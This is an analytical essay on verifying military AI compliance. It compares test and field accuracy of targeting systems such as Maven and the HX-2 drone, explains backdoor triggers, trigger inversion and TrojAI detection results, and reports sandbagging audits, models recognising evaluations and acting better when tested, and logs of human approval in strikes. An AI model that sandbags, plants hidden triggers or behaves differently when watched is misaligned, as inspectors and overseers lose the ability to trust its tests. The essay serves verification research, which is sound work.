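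Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but an air force can't easily photograph a rival's missiles. Weapons are therefore likely to operate in untested conditions a larger share of the time than cars are.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, had similar trouble when it moved between regions. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong in Maven's first deployment, in Somalia.

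According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy was about 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current models are probably more accurate. But a drop of 30 or 40 points between settings is far larger than the sampling error in any sensible test, so an inspector should not assume that better models have eliminated it.

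### The HX-2 on the range and at the front

Helsing's HX-2 strike drone offers the fullest recent comparison of test and field results. Its software picks out a target, a pilot confirms the choice, and the drone flies on alone. Helsing (2026) reported hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports 17 targets hit in a German trial and five in a British one. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that Germany's most senior general put the hit probability above 90%. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* that 15 of 17 drones hit during a US Army exercise there and the other two narrowly missed.

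Results from the Ukrainian front were much worse. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* describes a confidential briefing, according to which the HX-2 achieved its intended effect in five of 14 deployments (36%). Video links were unstable, and the camera had no zoom, so operators had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, attributes most of the failures to the drone rather than to Russian air defences. It adds that in a separate front-line test only a quarter of the drones launched, which Bloomberg's sources blamed on the catapult.

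With only 14 deployments, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. Even so, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between five of 14 and 15 of 17 less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But it may not mean that the tests were misleading. Defence officials and company representatives replied that the briefing covered an earlier configuration, and the Lithuanian exercise took place months later, so the soldiers there may have flown a better drone. Helsing also told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their wartime performance (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

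Other front-line reports disagree with one another. One unit had hits or near hits in about 40% of its missions, according to a passage from Die Welt quoted by IMI, a German research group critical of the arms trade. Soldiers of another brigade reported about 80% in a film by Ukrainian state media, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Field results can also overstate a weapon's performance, because crews choose when to fly. DW's reporter watched an HX-2 crew that had chosen the day for its weather and abandoned the mission when clouds came in.

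Much of the disagreement could come from what people count. Suppose 80% of drones launch, 60% of those reach the target area, and 90% of those hit an intended target. The hit rate per drone is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 43%. A range test that starts with the drone in the air near its target would give an equally correct figure of 90%.

To check compliance, an inspector has to know how many of the drones that attacked something attacked the wrong thing, and that number is not among the HX-2 figures. A drone that crashes on launch from its catapult wastes money but breaks no rule about human control or choice of target, and one that flies accurately into a bus may be recorded as a hit.

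A failed test is usually better evidence of how a drone will perform in the field than a successful one. The Virtus, made by Helsing's rival Stark, missed both of its targets at a British exercise in Kenya and failed twice more in a German evaluation, The Jerusalem Post reports. A drone that misses without jamming is unlikely to do better with it, but a hit doesn't show that the drone would work under jamming. Even a failed result may no longer apply once the maker changes the drone. Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, did poorly at first, but a Ukrainian sergeant told DW that after improvements it hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

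### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately tries to fool a vehicle recogniser. Suppose a model mislabels only vehicles under one kind of netting, and 1% of vehicles have it during the trials. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting on every vehicle, the error rate approaches 100%, even though the model is unchanged. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which requires even more testing.

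Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures less than half of the targets because the enemy still camouflages them. Missed targets are more a military problem than a legal one, but an enemy who disguises military trucks as civilian ones also makes wrongful attacks more likely. A test with clearly distinguishable vehicles would not measure that added risk.

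How often testers have to retest a system depends on how fast the opponent changes. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study by the Pentagon's outside advisers, considers present methods "generally adequate" for software that recognises major combat vehicles, since these change slowly. Makers of roadside bombs adapted so quickly that countermeasures needed updates within days or hours. At that pace, most testing would have to be automated, with a person reviewing the results. In electronic warfare, two systems may adapt to each other faster than people can react. For these systems, the board recommends fixed limits on inputs and outputs, which engineers test beforehand, and an alert when a system receives data unlike its training data.

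The board may be too optimistic about combat vehicles. It assumes that developers have training data from different environments, with and without objects that could confuse the model. The air force's experimental program lacked such data, and Maven's models failed on damaged tanks, which are common in any long war.

The board also warns that an attacker could influence the results by taking control of the test data. In verification, the suspect is often the owner, who controls the data from the start. This strengthens the case for the hidden test sets that Pentagon rules require, and for letting an inspector supply some of the test pictures.

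Adaptation can also improve results. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit modernised satellite equipment for the improved accuracy. These bombs are not necessarily learned systems, but their record should be read with the same caution, because accuracy measured in the field, like a test score, can be out of date within a year.

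### Language models that recognise a test

General-purpose language models, which now help staff sort intelligence and rank targets, are harder to test than vehicle recognisers. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out that these models do many tasks and change constantly, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. They also argue that rushing tests to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target could be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

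A vehicle recogniser with fixed parameters gives the same picture the same score on a test range and in battle. A language model may behave differently in a test than in an operation, because it works from a written account of its situation, and details in that account can suggest that it is being tested. Volkswagen exploited such clues with ordinary code, programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory.

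A language model can behave differently in tests and in the field without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers' safety reports have since described models whose written reasoning mentioned that they were probably being tested. Researchers have also found that some models behave better when they treat a situation as a test. These were mostly civilian tests, so they do not establish how a model advising a targeting staff would behave.

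If a model can recognise tests, the results could understate how often it breaks rules in the field. Suppose it ignores a restriction in 10% of the cases it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will find violations in 2% of them, because it treats only a fifth of them as real. If it treats every case in operations as real, the rate there will be 10%. Running more tests would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not close the gap between the two rates. A model could also mistake a real crisis for an exercise, and might then recommend something reckless.

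More realistic exercises would reduce the problem, but testers could not easily prove that a model was unaware it was being tested. Records from actual use are a better check, if someone later establishes which of the model's recommendations broke the rules.

### What would settle the question

Published comparisons of test and field performance for the same system would settle much of this dispute. Each comparison would need to identify the software version by its hash, use the same definition of failure in both settings, and count every launch, including drones that did not return. It would also need to describe the weather, terrain and jamming, and report wrong attacks separately from misses. Companies already publish some field figures. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reports that the president of the American firm Shield AI claims a hit rate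 of at least 75% in real conflicts for munitions that use its software. An inspector would need the number of launches and the test score for the same version to use that figure.

The samples would also have to be much larger than 14 or 17. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a recogniser's error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, staff would need about 430 checked outputs from each setting, which is feasible because one drone can produce thousands of outputs a day. Detecting a rise in wrong attacks from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 attacks in each setting, all with known outcomes. A large war produces enough attacks, but armies rarely learn what all of them hit. Statistical drift detectors could show when conditions had changed, but staff would still need the outcomes to measure how often attacks were wrong.

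At present, any estimate of a weapon's field error rate from its test error rate is largely a guess. Comparing the two rates for one weapon would describe only that weapon. If ten target-recognition systems had all made two to four times as many errors in the field as in tests, an inspector could reasonably take a 5% test error rate to mean 10% to 20% in operations. If the ratios ranged from one to 50, an inspector could not rely much on test scores without field data for the particular system.

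Armed forces could collect the data. The Defense Science Board recommended gathering it from training and operations, and Defence24 reports that Germany planned to tie its drone contracts to strict performance targets, which require somebody to measure performance. Secrecy is the larger obstacle, because an enemy who knew that a drone failed in fog would wait for those conditions. A force could publish figures for retired versions only, withholding any weakness that the current version shares.

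## Can examiners find a forbidden behaviour inside a trained model?

Tests reveal little about conditions that nobody tried, so an inspector might prefer to examine the model itself. Suppose a state has agreed not to field weapons that target people, and it gives inspectors a drone's vehicle recogniser, including the weights, training data and code. The recogniser ignores people in every test, but its developers have trained it to label a person as an armoured vehicle whenever a faint pattern of dots appears in one corner of the picture. In a war, the state's military could have the camera's software add the dots to every picture, and the model's hash would still match the approved one.

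Engineers use "trojan" or "backdoor" for a behaviour planted in a model, and "trigger" for the input that activates it. An examiner's chance of finding a backdoor depends partly on what the model's owner hands over.

### What each level of access allows

An examiner with query access can submit pictures and read the labels that come back. This is enough to check rules about performance, such as a maximum error rate on buses, within the usual limits of testing. It is much less useful for checking a ban, because the examiner has to submit a picture that contains the trigger. If the trigger is one exact arrangement of 40 black or white dots, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 pictures a second would take about 35 years. Triggers usually tolerate some variation, which shortens the search, but the examiner doesn't know the pattern's size or position either.

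Access to the weights allows a faster search, called trigger inversion. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a pattern, δ, which a program adds to pictures of people:

δ(new) = δ(old) − η · ∂L/∂δ

Here L measures how far the model is from giving the forbidden label, "armoured vehicle", so each step makes that label more likely. If the search ends with a small pattern that makes the model mislabel nearly everyone, the examiner has found either the trigger or an accidental weakness with the same effect. The examiner can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers and compare the model's structure with published designs. These methods help verify compliance with bans and with rules about a weapon's properties, but they don't show how soldiers used the weapon.

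Training data and development records can show what the developers intended. Thousands of pictures of soldiers labelled as targets, for example, would be strong evidence of a plan to attack people, and would be far easier to explain to a diplomat than an analysis of the model's weights. Auditors can also use the records to check compliance with process rules, such as a requirement to retest the model after retraining it.

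But the owner can remove incriminating pictures before the examination, and a few may be enough to plant a behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which poisoned examples made up 0.1% of a language model's early training data and still had effects that survived later safety training. At that rate, an examiner would have to read about 3,000 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might not recognise it, because attackers can make each example look innocent. Researchers have also planted behaviours by using only 15 pairs of examples to edit a language model's weights directly, which would leave no trace in the original training data.

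The strongest check on the records is to repeat the training and compare the result with the deployed weights. This requires the original code, data and random numbers, and even then small differences between processors can change the result. Repeating the training may be feasible for a small recogniser, but for a large language model it would cost about as much as the original training.

### TrojAI's 19,264 models

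IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to help buyers check models that somebody else had trained. According to the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Many of the early models classified traffic signs and misread a particular sign when a coloured polygon appeared on it. Some triggers worked only in one position or colour. In models that locate objects, a trigger could make an object disappear from the results.

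Research teams received sample models and wrote programs to detect the trojans. The evaluators then ran these programs on sealed models, with no internet connection and no intervention from the teams. Two methods came to dominate, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, usually with a classifier trained on known clean and trojaned models. It is quick but works best on small models, because the signs become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion needs much more computing and was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

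TrojAI scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In a 2024 round with 12 sealed language models, the best four teams all scored 1. Evaluators then tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Scores varied widely, and the worst were roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, scores typically dropped by less than 0.05, so detectors do not always miss unreliable triggers. Still, a force that wanted a secret mode might accept one that worked on only most of its drones if that made it harder to find.

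A perfect score on 12 models is also limited evidence that a detector is reliable. If six of the models had trojans and the detector found all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

The programme had problems with false alarms throughout. Models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake these for trojans. In an exploratory analysis of clean models that classify overhead images, evaluators found significantly fewer errors on military facilities between about 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes most of Ukraine and much of the Middle East. Nobody had planted that difference, but an inspector who found it in a rival's model would have reason to be suspicious. The inspector would need to know whether such a flaw was deliberate before accusing a government of cheating, although the cause would hardly matter under a rule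 about performance.

If trojans are rare, most accusations will be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Nine in ten of its accusations are correct when half the models have trojans, as in TrojAI, but only about one in twelve is correct when one model in a hundred has a trojan.

TrojAI's models also differed greatly from those a weapon would use. The largest had nine billion parameters, many of the image triggers were simple shapes, and teams had to rework their methods for each new kind of task. The first round came with 1,000 labelled sample models, whereas a rival state might hand over only one. Some later rounds came closer to this, with one clean model and one trojaned model. Neutral evaluators rather than adversaries made the trojans, and Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers in real attacks so far.

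Detection was much easier, however, when the evaluators had adapted a known model instead of training a new one, because the examiner could look for odd differences between the adapted model and the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing a language model's individual neurons before and after retraining helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If a military has adapted a public model, an inspector should therefore ask which one.

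### Auditing language models that hide something

A state may want a system to appear less capable than it is, particularly if a treaty defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, as the chair of the Geneva talks proposed. AI researchers call hiding a capability sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that tested whether examiners could detect it. One team prepared five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

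The examiners first had 160 person-hours to question the five models, read their answers and measure their internal activity. They judged one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and judged two correctly, the same number they would have got by accusing all five without examining them.

The sandbaggers were hard to detect from their answers because their makers had trained them to imitate a model that really was weaker. Probes, which are simple detectors of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better, but the double negatives caused errors. Retraining on a single correct answer worked best, restoring full performance in both sandbaggers. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. For a rule about capability,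 though, the inspector may only need to show that a few minutes of retraining would let a drone choose its own targets.

Five models and one team of examiners are too few to give a reliable success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a larger sample in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the examiner. They gave each of 56 versions of one 70-billion-parameter language model a hidden behaviour from a list of 14, which included flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

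| The agent's tools | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjusting internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only query access. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but the agent often ignored them, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. Access to the weights therefore has limited value for an examiner who cannot interpret the results.

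Success also depended on how a model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when a model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. The tools added much less when the training had used examples of the behaviour itself, so a government trying to hide a forbidden behaviour would presumably choose that method.

The 58% is probably too high for a real inspection in one respect, because every model had a behaviour to find and the agent knew it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how often the agent would report a behaviour in a model that had none, and even a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Neither exercise used a model built for military work or dealt with classified data or sensors. The models in both were closer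 to a language model that advises a targeting staff than to a drone's vehicle recogniser.

### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, once hoped to explain a model completely. An examiner could then look for a forbidden rule much as a programmer does in ordinary code, instead of searching for clues. The AI company Anthropic had one of the leading teams with that goal. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. The need had also become more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had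 described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. Its two parts both start as copies of the language model under study. One, V, turns a list of the model's internal numbers, h, into a written description. The other, R, is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both parts to make R(V(h)) as close to h as possible. Leaving out important information makes the numbers harder to recover, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

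Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the translator revealed cases in which the model had treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. If a language model behaves better when it recognises a test, an examiner could set aside the results in which the translator showed that recognition. In a separate trial on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the translator did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

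But training rewards V for descriptions that let R recover the numbers, and does not directly reward V for making those descriptions true. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but judges them not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic also has a large advantage over an arms inspector, because it trained the models and has all the records. The method does not transfer directly to a vehicle recogniser, because a copy of a model that produces only labels cannot write a description.

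An inspector who finds a forbidden behaviour also has to convince other people that it exists. Taylor and colleagues had a referee score how clearly the examiners' evidence supported each accusation, and the probe results proved hard to explain and validate. One AI model's description of another's internal activity is unlikely to provide the generally accepted evidence that Fujimoto and Benz found missing, because the accused government can produce another model that describes the activity differently. For now, these tools are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

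### What the undetectability theorem rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give any model a behaviour that no practical number of queries will reveal. Under the same assumptions, they proved that a behaviour planted in certain kinds of model can stay hidden even from an examiner who has the weights and training data.

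So an examiner who finds nothing cannot certify that a model is clean, at least if its developer was skilled and wanted to cheat. This is a serious problem for a treaty, where the suspected cheat is usually the developer, but less so for a ministry that worries mainly about careless suppliers. Examiners can still find some trojans despite the theorem, and TrojAI's teams found many. No one has proved the stronger result, which covers examiners with full access, for the ordinary methods used to train vehicle recognisers. The theorem also does not apply to safeguards outside the model, such as a checkpoint that stops the recogniser from firing the weapon.

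Inspectors could also try to remove a trojan without finding it, for example by having a neutral laboratory retrain the model on data the laboratory trusts. TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the trigger's effect that disappeared by the share of normal performance that remained. Removing 90% of the effect while keeping 95% of the performance would score 0.86. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but the best for language models scored only 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from models and found that most seemed to hide it instead. A state that promised to delete its drone's ability to recognise people might therefore leave that ability in place, perhaps without realising it.

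### What would settle the question

Blind trials on realistic military models with known faults would show how much examiners can find. A neutral laboratory could train vehicle recognisers on video and infrared images from real drones, and adapt language models for targeting work. Some models would contain faults that break real rules, such as a secret mode for attacking people or a tendency to perform badly in tests. Others would have only accidental flaws, so the trial would also measure false accusations. The people planting the faults should be rewarded for fooling the examiners, as Taylor's red team tried to do, because a state that cheated would try just as hard.

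The organisers would need enough models to give a useful answer. If examiners found all of 60 planted faults, their miss rate on faults of that kind would probably be below 5%. Each group of examiners would need about 75 faulty models to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 36% from one of 58%, as in the first two rows of the AuditBench results. TrojAI shows that a test of this size is affordable for small recognisers. It would cost much more for large language models, and the organisers would have to repeat all the tests as methods of hiding faults improved.

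Separate groups of examiners should work with queries alone, with the weights, and with the full training records. If the weights helped as little as they did in AuditBench, negotiators could ask only for query access and let the owner keep the weights, its most closely guarded file, private. If examiners with the weights found nearly every fault and those without them found half, examiners working under a treaty that denied access to the weights would miss about half the faults they could otherwise find.

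## Do records show what the system did and what a person decided?

An inspector can use logs to find out what a system did without explaining how its weights produced that behaviour. Engagement records and continuous monitoring both depend on this. Logs are good evidence of what sensors measured and which buttons people pressed, but much weaker evidence of what a person understood when pressing a button, and rules about human control depend on that understanding.

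### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

Recorded data has corrected a false account of an attack before. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that day that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship at high speed. Several crew members remembered it that way too.

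When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded radar data, identification signals and the operators' actions at their consoles on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off. It was at about 12,000 feet when the captain fired, although a crew member had reported it at about 7,800 feet and descending. The tapes also contained only a civilian identification code from the aircraft, although the crew had reported a military one. Less than seven weeks after the shootdown, the Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report, which contradicted the Pentagon's first account.

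The tapes did not show why trained people had reported the opposite of what their instruments measured. Fogarty suggested that the operator who reported the military code had left his equipment pointed at the airfield in Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. He thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role in the mistaken altitude reports. In a 1992 thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway pointed to the track numbers that the system gave aircraft. The airliner's number had changed, and the system had reassigned the old one to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong altitude. The investigators also had to rely heavily on testimony for what the crew had said to one another.

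The tapes also could not show whether the captain had exercised proper judgement. He had less than four minutes to decide, and Fogarty judged him by what his crew had told him rather than by what the radar had measured. His decision would have looked inexplicable from the radar data alone and correct from the crew's reports alone. The inquiry needed both, because a person can make a reasonable decision on false information.

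The Navy also controlled what the public learned. The published report did not disclose that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe acknowledged this in 1992, after Newsweek published its investigation, *Sea of Lies*.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct output from the ship's system, but the usual worry about AI-supported targeting is that people will accept incorrect output. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in *'Lavender'*, an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

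According to these officers, Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

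If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. But the sample would give a reliable estimate only for the list staff drew it from. Abraham's sources said the number of names depended on the score required, and a lower threshold would probably have let in more errors. They also said the system sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

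The Israeli army denied most of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition.

Outsiders have only the officers' testimony and the army's denial, but ordinary logs could settle much of the dispute. They would show when an analyst opened each file, when it was approved, and which documents were opened in between. If the typical interval was 20 seconds and analysts opened nothing but Lavender's entry, the army's description would be wrong, at least about practice. If analysts usually spent an hour reading the source reports, the officers' experience would have been exceptional. The logs would also show whether another analyst had already studied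 the same person, in which case a 20-second final check would be less alarming.

### What each party has said about Minab

More is known about the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026, but the role of AI in it remains unclear. The intended target was the Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next door. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a July 2026 report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, summarises CNN's account of the satellite images. In 2013 the base and the school shared a compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard.

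Three sources told CNN that two American target databases, MIDB and MARS, contained warnings that staff must update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Under pressure to produce targets quickly, staff updated the entries for missile launchers and aircraft first and did not update many less urgent entries, some of them ten years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that senior commanders disregarded the warnings for "expediency", and that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

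These details point to old data and human haste, but they do not rule out a role for AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting platform from Palantir. Press accounts disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. A New York Times report, which the Oman Observer carried as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. It also says that military investigators examined whether AI was to blame.

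The Pentagon has not publicly answered the question. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

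These statements could all be true. Maven could have worked as designed and passed on an entry ten years out of date. A human could have made the final decision without seeing a warning. Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, may well have had no access to the classified logs needed to answer the question.

The investigation has been slow. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. But by mid-July its leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month.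 On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them. The Vincennes inquiry published its main findings in less than a fifth of that time.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission called the school "clearly identifiable". That finding concerns what a careful observer could have seen, and it does not establish what the officer who approved the strike saw.

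### Which records would decide it

AI could have contributed to the Minab strike in several ways, and each would have left different traces.

| What may have happened | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| Staff took the site from an old database, and AI made no difference | An entry older than the campaign, with no AI output among the documents used for approval |
| AI moved the site up the list | A higher rank after Maven or Claude had processed the list |
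| AI left out the warning | A warning in the text given to the model, but none in its summary |
| Maven displayed the warning and someone dismissed it | The warning on a screen, with the name of the person who closed it and the time |
| Maven never received the warning | A warning in MIDB or MARS that is missing from the copy in Maven |

The last two rows matter most for human control. An officer who dismissed a warning made a decision, perhaps a reckless one, but if the screen never displayed the warning, the officer was badly informed and responsibility would shift towards whoever designed the connection between the databases. According to the public reports, the warnings existed, but the reports don't identify who saw them. Investigators would need the screen as it appeared at the moment of approval, because a database searched months later may contain corrections made after the February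 approval.

The kind of engagement record Altmann proposes would miss most of this because it begins just before an operator selects the target. That makes sense for a drone that hunts vehicles, but what happened to the school depended on a database entry that analysts had failed to update over the previous decade. For fixed targets, the record has to show who created the target file, which images they used, when anyone last checked it, and every warning attached to it.

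The speed of the campaign does not establish that people had too little time to judge each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the work, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target, and planners may have prepared many of the files long before. Only the times recorded for individual files would show how long anyone spent on the school.

### Why a logged approval proves little

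Most systems record that an authorised person approved an attack, but an inspector can learn almost nothing from a single approval about how carefully that person decided. Suppose a model's suggestions are right 95% of the time. A careful officer who approves all the correct ones and misses a fifth of the wrong ones will approve 96 in every 100, while a careless officer will approve all 100. A single approval is therefore about equally likely from either officer. A long series is more useful, because the careful officer would approve 100 suggestions in a row less than 2% of the time.

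Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments support this view, although the size of the effect varies widely.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a military decision. In two studies, about 560 people looked at briefly displayed aerial images, classified each as showing enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the images were hard to judge, so some willingness to take advice was reasonable, even though this advice contained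 no information.

Professionals also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. Language models can have a similar effect. In a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave one group error-free advice from a language model and the other group advice with deliberate mistakes in half the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower.

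Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect in a study of 28 pathologists. The pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Giving their own estimate first may have protected the pathologists from wrong advice, but the task also differed from Dratsch's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

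A short training course could make operators trust AI more without making them better at judging when it is right. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little deferred to it too readily, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most.

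None of these experiments used real targeting staff in a war. They give reason to doubt approvals in general, but they cannot establish that a particular officer deferred to a machine on a particular day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. An inspector cannot tell from the approval in the log whether an analyst considered questioning a recommendation, because the entry is the same either way.

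### What a record would have to hold

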